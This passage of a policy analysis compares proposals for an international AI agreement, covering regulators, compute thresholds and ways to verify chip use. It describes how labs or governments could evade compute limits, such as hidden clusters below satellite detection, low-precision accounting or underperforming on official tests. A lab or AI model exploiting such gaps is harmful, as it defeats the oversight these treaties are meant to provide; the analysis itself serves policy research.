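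Belfield expects China to be absent, which is the bigger difficulty for a three-power agreement. He thinks hostility between the American and Chinese governments, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage make an agency starting with only American allies more likely. China could still gain access to chips by adopting the agency's standards, which would be a better offer than a flat export ban.

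Aguirre would bring China in earlier. The United States would first tell companies to stop any training run above his limit and require them to register large runs within about a year. It would then negotiate with China and the countries that make advanced chips to set up an agency. Companies would report to their own governments and to the agency, which could lower the limit if training methods improved or raise it if labs found convincing safety guarantees. The United States would say from the start that it might lift its own pause if other countries did not follow.

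The third possibility, mutual recognition, would require the least. Security rules may prevent an institute from examining the internal workings of a foreign model, so Scholefield and colleagues think institutes would have to accept each other's results. The American and British institutes have already tested models together, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their governments are close allies. An American official would have to trust a Chinese institute's report on a Chinese model that anyone in the United States could download the next day. It is also unclear which Chinese institute would write that report. In early 2025 China had no official counterpart to the American and British institutes, although researchers had identified five institutions that did similar work between them.

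ControlAI's plan for other governments assumes that each country can have an independent regulator. This is doubtful in China, where regulators work under the Communist Party and have limited power to resist its priorities. China's civil nuclear industry is a more realistic model, because IAEA inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that are technically competent but not politically independent. An AI agreement could likewise require competent regulators and outside checks rather than independence.

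The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the British safety institute should be an independent technical body without regulatory powers. Labs might well share less with testers who could refuse them a licence. A country could avoid this by assigning testing and licensing to separate bodies, but the licensing body would then have to rely on the testers' judgement of the model.

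### The rules already in force

The EU has the most complete set of rules. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the largest models to evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computation threshold, which may be before training ends. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, require changes and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

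Under the EU AI Act, a lab can train or release a model without the Commission's approval, so the Act does not create a licence. But the Commission can do afterwards most of what a licensing authority would do beforehand. In an early test of the reporting duty, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to the Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, while recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be badly suited to such events. The article's full title qualifies its claim with the words "If We're Lucky", and one disclosure does not prove that the Act would force a less willing company to report.

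In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, but since January 2026 state law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Neither state has a regulator that approves models before release.

US federal arrangements are voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, deals mainly with cybersecurity. It encourages labs to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models thirty days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework for these reviews is confidential. In September, the advocacy group Americans for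 Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others asked Trump to publish it. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell what the government tests for or what it does when a model performs badly, which would make it hard for another country to recognise the results.

The safeguards in the White House Accord resemble the governance audits in the conditional treaty, but under the Accord no official can refuse permission if an audit goes badly.

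Proposals for federal legislation have made little progress. The White House's national policy framework (2026) was still a proposal in July, and *The Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, is a discussion draft. Under ARI's more detailed plan, the government would set binding standards, examine labs, fine those that failed and issue emergency orders that courts could quickly review. For now, the federal government's strongest tool is export controls, which it used to hold back two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026.

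China is the only one of the three that checks many AI services before the public can use them. Under its Interim Measures of 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A national standard lists 31 risks that companies should test for, many of them about content, such as material that threatens state power or discriminates against a group. The Interim Measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally. China's official AI safety framework discusses loss of control, but companies have no duty to follow it.

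| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | AI Act | State laws; voluntary federal arrangements | Interim Measures and technical standards |
| What brings a model under them | Training computation | In California, training computation and, for some duties, company revenue | A service for the public |
| Approval before training | None | None | None |
| Checks before release | The lab evaluates the model | The government encourages early access | The company tests and files the service |
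| Main dangers covered | Misuse, loss of control and other systemic risks | Catastrophic harm in state laws; mainly cybersecurity in the federal order | Mainly unlawful or harmful content |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission can order its withdrawal | The federal government can use export controls | The authorities can keep a service from the public |

The EU and California have the most similar rules. Both use training computation to decide which models to regulate, and both require companies to report serious incidents. All three powers also have some experience collecting information from labs around the time a model is released. An agreement could build on this by specifying what labs should report and having the three powers share the reports.

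A common licence would require much more. None of the three approves training runs, so each would need a new law. The three would also have to test for the same dangers. A chatbot that passes a Chinese test for politically acceptable answers may still run on a model that can break into a computer network, and a European evaluation of cyber abilities would not satisfy Chinese censors.

### Would licences protect the largest labs?

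Licensing can help established companies by making it expensive for newcomers to compete. The largest labs have lawyers and security teams, and they employ many of the experts whom a regulator would need. They can also influence the rules as officials write them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described the June order as an important step. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order provides for thirty days of access, down from ninety in an earlier draft. The change suited the companies, but this does not show that they wrote the order.

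Belfield replies that the rules would apply to only five to ten very large companies, for which compliance would cost little compared with training. No ordinary start-up could afford a frontier training run anyway. This reply is persuasive for the hypothetical run above, which would cost about $430 million if renting an H100 costs $2 an hour. It is weaker for ControlAI's training licence, which starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size would cost about $14 million at the same rental price, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

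An agreement could spare smaller firms by regulating companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that the rules apply to developers that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computation. A start-up that trained one fairly large model might be exempt, while the regulator could still examine work that a major lab never released, such as OpenAI's research system. But the rules could miss a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

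Under ControlAI's plan, the American regulator would get part of its budget from fees on the companies it oversees, as the US Food and Drug Administration does. It would not have to negotiate with Congress for that money every year, but it may hesitate to upset the companies that pay the fees. To guard against this, ControlAI would balance the political parties on the commission and use outside scientific advisers. Neither would help much if both parties were close to the industry. Auditors can also be lenient to keep their clients, so in the final phase of ARI's plan the government would choose the auditor for each kind of risk.

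### Could regulators keep up?

Regulators are small compared with the labs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading labs have about 5,000 technical staff. The European Commission planned in 2024 to have about 140 people in its AI Office, many of them lawyers, economists and policy staff. Congress gave the American safety institute about $10 million that year, and the British government started its institute with £100 million in 2023. Some of these bodies have probably grown since then. By comparison, in 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had nearly 3,000 employees and a budget of more than $900 million.

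A shortage of staff matters most when the law sets a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, would have to test frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a lab could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI lacked the people or equipment to keep up with every new model, labs could release some models before it had finished testing them.

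Funding is probably the easier problem to solve. A fee of 1% on ten training runs like the hypothetical one would raise about $43 million a year, more than four times what Congress gave the institute in 2024. Skilled people are harder to find, because labs can pay them far more than a government usually can. Private auditors could do the routine work, leaving officials to run the tests that need security clearance or access to a model's inner workings. If countries recognised each other's results, their institutes could also specialise. One could concentrate on biological risks, for example, and another on how models work internally.

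Belfield expected the workload to be manageable because each company would carry out only one or two frontier runs a year. Labs now release new versions more often than that, and evaluations during training would add to the work. A regulator could reduce the load by examining only models that differed substantially from approved ones, but someone would still have to judge which differences mattered.

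The law could also give labs a strong reason to want a well-funded regulator by barring them from proceeding without approval, as in Belfield's later stages. An understaffed regulator would then delay their products, whereas under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, understaffing means that models are released untested. Labs would have an equally strong reason to press for quick approvals, so the law would also have to protect officials who took longer to review a model that worried them.

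## Where would the compute threshold be set, and would it hold?

The proposed bans on training start at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so the loosest would allow a run a thousand times larger than the strictest. The thresholds differ because Scher and colleagues want to hold labs slightly below their 2025 level, while *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would set the limit above the models that existed at the time.

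Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a law meant to reduce AI's dangers must identify the models that warrant attention. A threshold for this purpose is easier to set than one for a ban, because if it is somewhat too low, officials waste time on harmless models, which is a less serious mistake than forbidding them.

### The proposed limits

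*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found threshold figures in only four. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while the American AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, used 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, also used 10²⁶, and so does California's current law.

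The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has suggested extra scrutiny for models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a range that it thinks Washington and Beijing might both accept, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

| Proposal or law | Strict threshold (FLOP) | Regulated threshold (FLOP) | Limit on computing speed |
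|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵, as an example | None | None fixed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second; ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | For running models: reporting above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second; ban above 10²⁰ |
| EU AI Act | None | 10²⁵ | None |
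| California's law | None | 10²⁶ | None |
| AI Diffusion Framework (dropped) | None | 10²⁶ | None |
| Strategic Foresight Group | None | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, with a test of capability | None |

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe 10²⁵ as a compute threshold that regulatory proposals often cite, above which a model would get more scrutiny. Their framework would work with almost any limit. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, list the figure as a ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

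The limits on speed, in FLOP per second, are easy to confuse with the limits on total training computation, in FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit anyone from running a cluster faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years. A cluster just slow enough to need no licence (10¹⁷ FLOP per second) would take the same time to reach the licensing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. ControlAI uses the same two licensing figures in its plan for an American regulator.

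A treaty would have to specify whether a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second applied to chips' rated speed or to the speed they reach in training. If it applied to rated speed, a lab could have about 10,000 H100s. But chips in a real training run reach perhaps 40% of their rated speed, so a run that would take three years at full speed would take about eight. If the limit applied to the speed reached in training, a lab could have 25,000 H100s and finish the run in three years.

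In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on how fast a finished AI system can run, not on how fast a lab can train one. He thinks governments could probably prevent runaway superintelligence by combining this speed limit with a hard cap on total computation. The speed limit is generous, since a system running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day, more than DeepSeek-V3's entire training used.

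### Which models exceed them

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so a compute limit can be converted directly into time and money. The costs below assume a rental price of $2 an hour for each H100 and exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

| Training computation | Time on 10,000 H100s | Rental cost | Known models above this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 42 minutes | $14,000 | GPT-3 (2020) and almost every well-known chatbot since |
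| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | $1.4 million | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | $14 million | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | $140 million | Probably Grok 4 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | $1.4 billion | None confirmed |

Scher and colleagues give training compute estimates of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B. The figures for GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) and Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶) are outside estimates by Epoch AI and could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

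OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how much compute they used to train their 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, so outsiders cannot say which of the higher limits these models exceed. Aguirre chose 10²⁷ because it was larger than any run at the time, but that may no longer be true, since a cluster of a million H100-equivalents could finish such a run in about a month. Governments would need the labs' own totals to know whether a ban at 10²⁷ would forbid anything labs were already doing.

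At the bottom of the scale, small changes in assumptions make a large difference to the estimated time. Sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP at the speed used here, but Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days. They assume that the chips run at half their full speed and use 8-bit numbers, which H100s process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Their proposed treaty would count every operation in full, however low its precision. Without that rule, a lab could do twice as many operations in a less precise format and claim to have stayed within the limit.

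These estimates also show a problem with the range suggested for Washington and Beijing, which has some political support. GCSP reports that South Korea's AI law and a framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, both refer to roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, and that an American discussion draft proposes a similar figure. But DeepSeek's two models used less than a twentieth of that. If Chinese labs can still get such results with that little compute, a threshold of 10²⁶ would apply mostly to American labs, and Congress would probably object. Chinese training runs may have grown since then, and the labs' current compute totals could show whether this objection still holds.

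The Strategic Foresight Group would also look for capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. If a model had to meet both conditions, a lab that merely caught up with the leader would escape scrutiny, however large its model was. Since Chinese labs are about six months behind, this could exempt most of their work. Making either condition sufficient would prevent that but cover more models.

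### How long a limit would last

Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴. This leaves a tenfold margin, which shrinks as training methods improve. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a margin of *m* lasts log *m* ÷ log *r* years.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts | Thousandfold margin lasts |
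|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. It comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed halved about every eight months. Their 95% range was five to fourteen months, or a yearly fall of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. Aguirre cites 2.5 times a year for image recognition. Some later estimates for language models are well above Ho's range, and the sixfold and sixteenfold rows show what these would mean for a treaty.

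The estimates differ partly because some measure how fast developers invent better methods and others measure how fast they copy existing results. Copying is faster, since the copier can learn from the first model's published methods or from its answers. The copying rate matters more for a treaty, because negotiators want to know how soon a second developer could reproduce a dangerous model with compute below the limit, by whatever means.

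Even the threefold rate is a problem for the lowest proposed ban. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and at that rate a lab could have trained an equally good model a year later with about 10²⁴ FLOP. Another advance as large as the transformer would use up most of a tenfold margin at once.

Supporters of a cap concede much of this. Aguirre writes that if the image-recognition rate also applied to the most capable systems, a limit on computation would not stay useful for very long. He still wants a limit because it would gain time. He also says that unless the limit is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent an AI powerful enough to cause serious social disruption. His 10²⁷ limit is meant to block superintelligence, while licensing and liability would cover the models below it.

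A reader of a post by MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, thought it possible that someone could build a superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 28 hours at full speed. He argued that nobody could enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on one. There is no direct evidence that so little computation would be enough. But if the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁰ in a little over eight years, and Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

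A limit might last longer than the table suggests, because a halt might itself slow the search for better methods and because a given ability may become less dangerous over time. Once software companies have repaired the flaws that a 2026 model can exploit, a similar model trained cheaply in 2029 would do less damage. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders might eventually secure critical computer systems, but expect attackers to be ahead for a time. They are more pessimistic about biological weapons, which may remain much easier to use than to defend against. A limit aimed at cyber attacks could therefore fall more slowly than one aimed at engineered diseases.

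Because better hardware fits the same amount of computation into a smaller building, it makes a limit easier to break, though it doesn't change what the limit allows. Aguirre estimates that running models at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second takes about 1,000 H100s but only about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Labs are also learning to train one model across several sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which chips could train a large model with about a hundredth of the usual communication between them.

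If labs can keep scaling up, as they could under a licensing agreement, a fixed threshold also becomes too broad. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and many of them will probably be ordinary products by then. A small, efficient model with dangerous abilities could still remain below the threshold.

### What a training total leaves out

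Training computation is not a good measure of what a model can do, which makes the limits harder to defend. It was a better measure when labs put nearly all their computation into one long initial run, but they now have several ways to make a model more capable that add little or nothing to its training total.

The simplest way around a threshold on training computation is to spend more computation when people use the model. An operator can let it work on a problem for longer, or have it produce many answers and choose the best. Aguirre therefore applies his limit of 10²⁷ operations to all the computation behind an answer, including the computation used to generate it. The EU's threshold covers only training computation.

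Labs also keep training models after the initial run, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the lab's software rewards the attempts that succeed. Scher and colleagues handle this most carefully. They count reinforcement learning as training and set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the treaty. That limit is about a thirtieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

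DeepSeek's work shows why this limit has to be so much lower than the main one. The company turned a version of V3 into R1, a model much better at mathematics and programming, mainly through reinforcement learning. The rounded estimates for the two models differ by about 10²⁴ FLOP, so the extra training may have used several times what the treaty would allow. But it was a small fraction of the total, and a rule covering only the initial run would not have applied to it. The treaty sets the 10²³ limit for each run, so its wording may also need tightening to prevent a lab from getting around the limit by doing one run after another on the same model.

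The compute behind a distilled model is harder to count. In distillation, a lab trains a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives the small model some of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Aguirre would count the larger model's training here too, under a general rule that traces all the computation that contributed to a model, stopping wherever a person has significantly changed the material.

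That is the right principle, but it would be difficult to apply. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI systems, so a strict reading would add GPT-4's training compute to the total of almost any new model. A treaty could exempt text that can be shown to predate the spread of AI writing. A Chinese lab that distilled an American model through ordinary paid access also could not calculate its own total, because the American lab keeps its model's training compute secret.

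Aguirre's accounting also has a gap, because trial models that people examine and discard do not count towards the total of the model they keep. A lab could train ten models with 10²⁶ FLOP each, release the best, and report only 10²⁶ FLOP. Counting all ten would be stricter, but it would penalise a lab for abandoning a model that looked unsafe.

### What could replace or support it

An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. ControlAI's proposal would partly do this by prohibiting dangerous abilities in models of any size. But the developer of a small model would not need a training licence, so the regulator might learn about the model only after something had gone wrong.

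Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger for a ban, because nobody can test for a danger that nobody has thought of. They would instead use the tests to adjust the compute threshold. Officials would choose a broad set of tests and record how much compute models needed to reach a given score. If a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP matched the score of an older one trained with 10²⁵, the limit would fall by the same proportion. The tests would only have to show how efficient training had become, not detect danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a large safety margin because tests are imprecise, and they leave open which tests to use.

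This is probably the best use of capability tests in a treaty, though it gives labs a reason to cheat. A lab that revealed an unusually efficient model would lower the limit for everyone, including itself, so it might keep the model secret or let it do badly on the official tests. Regulators would need access to unreleased models, and they might also need to reward labs that reported their advances.

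Other hardware measurements add less. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered how quickly chips can move data in and out of memory and exchange it with each other. Both speeds affect how large a model a cluster can train in practice, but they vary so much between systems that they would be more useful in a follow-up investigation than as a clear legal limit.

A limit on all the computing a lab does in a year would solve more of the counting problem. Initial training, reinforcement learning, discarded trials and running models would all count, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. A lab with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A yearly limit of 10²⁶ would let it use only about 8,000 of them year-round. But serving customers would use up the same allowance as research, so a popular lab would have to choose between serving its users and training its next model.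 Distillation would remain a problem whenever the larger model belonged to another company.

The Carnegie Endowment's proposal to select companies by their yearly spending on AI research or computation has a similar advantage, and accountants already check spending. It works fairly well for deciding whom to regulate, but it would be a weak ceiling because a fixed budget would buy more computation every year as chips become cheaper for the work they do. Spending would also be hard to compare between an American company that pays market prices and a Chinese one that gets subsidised electricity or state-owned chips.

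Regulators could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far and examine, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. This would keep the number of models manageable as the industry grew. But the threshold would rise just as the previous year's most dangerous abilities became cheap to reproduce, so this approach suits an agreement meant to address risks from only the newest models.

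Nearly every proposal includes some form of regular revision to the threshold. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold and add other criteria quickly, without taking a new law through Parliament, and Al Ramiah and colleagues hold up this procedure as a model. A treaty between rivals could not easily copy it, because neither the United States nor China would let a body it did not control rewrite the limits.

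The treaty could lower the limit by a fixed factor every year unless both governments agreed to leave it unchanged, so neither could block a cut alone. If the factor were three, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would fall to 10²⁵ in a little over four years and 10²⁴ in a little over six. Governments might accept this more readily than an immediate ban at 10²⁴, since the early cuts would affect few models or none.

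Later cuts to the threshold would be harder to enforce. A lab willing to spend ninety days on a forbidden run would need about 320,000 H100s to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, 3,200 to reach 10²⁵ and 320 to reach 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten think that detection becomes much less reliable below about 10,000 chips, even when nobody is hiding them. If the threshold were lowered to keep pace with better training methods, inspectors could therefore no longer be confident of finding a secret cluster well before the threshold reached the limit that Scher and colleagues want from the start.

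## How could each power check the others?

Neither the United States nor China would limit its own labs on the other's promise alone. Koopmanschap and Barten divide compliance checking into three tasks: keeping newly made chips inside a monitored system, finding existing chips that someone has hidden, and confirming that monitored chips do only what the agreement allows. An agreement needs all three, because even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would not detect an undeclared one.

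The eight proposals in the comparison give the most detail on monitored chips and much less on hidden ones. The plans by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include no method for finding hidden chips.

How one power could check another depends on whether a company or its government is cheating. The Chinese authorities can search the premises and demand the sales records of a Chinese company that hides chips from them, but those powers don't help the United States if the Chinese government itself is hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave cheating by governments aside and assume that each government enforces the rules at home. Scher and colleagues consider it the more critical problem, and their draft halt treaty lets the United States and China each run independent checks through their intelligence services.

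### Following new chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could track new chips with today's methods, because so few firms can make them. TSMC fabricates most of the processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from these factories through testing, packaging and assembly into a server, until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. Some of these factories also make phone chips, but AI chips are easy to tell apart by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

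The host country would then enter the chip's location and serial number in a register, which it would update at least every 90 days. An owner who wanted to move the chip would have to give two weeks' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction, since someone might otherwise repair them.

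Someone also has to confirm that chips stay at their registered locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install security cameras, and they could start immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, each chip could answer signals from servers at known locations, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. This would avoid the visits, but each chip would need to hold a secret key to prove its identity, and today's chips probably do not protect such keys well enough against a determined government.

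The physical method has a large-scale precedent in nuclear safeguards. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Chips are smaller than most nuclear equipment and number in the millions, but most are in a few large buildings.

However, most of the important factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States, the EU and China could not run this system by themselves. Of the firms named here, only Micron is American, and the EU would mainly track ASML's machines. Washington could not trust the count unless American inspectors were also inside China's chip factories, even though their output is small.

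Smugglers may have brought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China despite American export controls. The United States enforces those controls without Beijing's help, whereas an agreement would oblige Beijing to stop the smuggling. How much that would help depends on whether Beijing wanted the agreement to succeed. If tracking chips failed altogether, governments could halt production of AI chips until it worked. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort because so few factories would have to close.

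### Finding the chips that already exist

Tracking new chips would not cover the millions already sold. The law would require owners to declare those chips, and most would enter the system that way. Officials would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. An owner who had bought 5,000 chips but declared 3,000 would have to account for the other 2,000.

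Public information already allows some checking. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It has located facilities holding only 15% of the total, about three million chips. That share is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites, using permits, company documents and satellite images. A regulator that knew who owned a chip could ask the owner where it was.

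The other 4.5 million chips are more worrying. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work would trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips. There is no sign that anyone has built such clusters, and Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government facilities probably did not exist yet.

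Satellites can help find the largest sites. An H100 with its supporting equipment draws about a kilowatt, so 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. Such a cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are visible from above and would look out of place on most buildings of that size.

The view that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts comes from a single piece of open research. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four cases are too few to establish where detection stops working, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods. But the result fits Koopmanschap and Barten's point that cooling equipment looks more ordinary as a facility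 gets smaller.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large buildings, substations and waste heat | High; the press has reported many such sites |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | Uncertain |
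| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | Low without records or informants |

Electricity records have the same weakness. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 large mining sites in the United States alone. Inspectors can therefore use power data to decide where to look, but not to confirm what a site is used for.

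The search for hidden chips gets harder as the threshold falls, because a smaller forbidden run needs a smaller cluster, which gives off fainter signals and might resemble many more ordinary buildings. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site in the first group, but hardly every site in the second. Tracking new chips and watching declared ones do not get harder in this way, because inspectors already know which chips to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

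Ten thousand H100s, a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, thirty times the strict threshold in Scher and colleagues' treaty. Deliberate concealment would make such a cluster even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

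Hidden chips would become somewhat less of a problem over time if all new chips went into monitored sites, because the hidden stock could not grow and its chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The search for them would then matter most in the first few years. Better training methods would counteract this decline by letting each remaining chip do more.

### Informants and surprise inspections

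People can reveal what satellites miss, since even a secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues propose protecting informants from dismissal and prosecution, cancelling any contract that forbids them to speak, and offering asylum to them and their families. Governments could also pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the money it recovers, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

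Governments could set up such a programme quickly, but nobody can say in advance how well it would work. A small project staffed by loyal people might never produce an informant. The programme would also favour whichever side could more easily recruit in the other's country. An American engineer can talk to a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer on a state project would probably have to leave the country first.

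A credible report could lead to a surprise inspection. Under the draft treaty, any member could ask for one, including a European government. If the Council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Both the host country and the country requesting the inspection would have to approve the team. No country would have to accept more than twenty inspections a year.

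Apart from the American and Chinese vetoes, these terms look strict. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since it gives members the right to inspect any facility at short notice and the host cannot refuse. No member has ever used that right. Governments may hesitate to make an accusation that could be wrong, or to invite one in return, so a right to inspect does not guarantee inspections.

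### Checking what monitored chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are computing. Under a halt, they mainly need to know whether a data centre is running existing models for customers, which the agreement allows, or training a new one. Cameras can show that nobody has removed a chip, but they can't distinguish between these uses because the chip looks the same in both.

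One approach is for the operator to declare every job its chips run and for inspectors to check the declarations, to show that too little chip time was left over for a forbidden run. The accuracy required depends on the compute limit. If an operator could account for 99% of the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that 100,000 H100s can perform in a year, the missing 1% would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too little to break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but thirteen times a limit of 10²⁴. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator would have to account for more than 99.9% of the chips' time.

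A method that allows a small error across a whole site becomes less useful as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower threshold does not fundamentally weaken checks on known chips, and they are right if inspectors can watch each chip reliably or switch it off.

Inspectors could check the accounts by picking some of the declared jobs and rerunning them to see whether the results match. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted with the lab's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Repeating a job exactly is also difficult, because small differences in how chips carry out a calculation can change a model's output.

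Sensors could provide a check that does not rely on the operator's word. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for about 23 hours. Software learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a model. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training, even though Kimpson disguised some of the training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds.

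This is a good result for a single chip and a very small model, but false alarms could be a problem on a larger scale. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, and the chip was idle for all but about half an hour. At the same rate, separate sensors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms from isolated chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but nobody has yet shown that this works in a real data centre.

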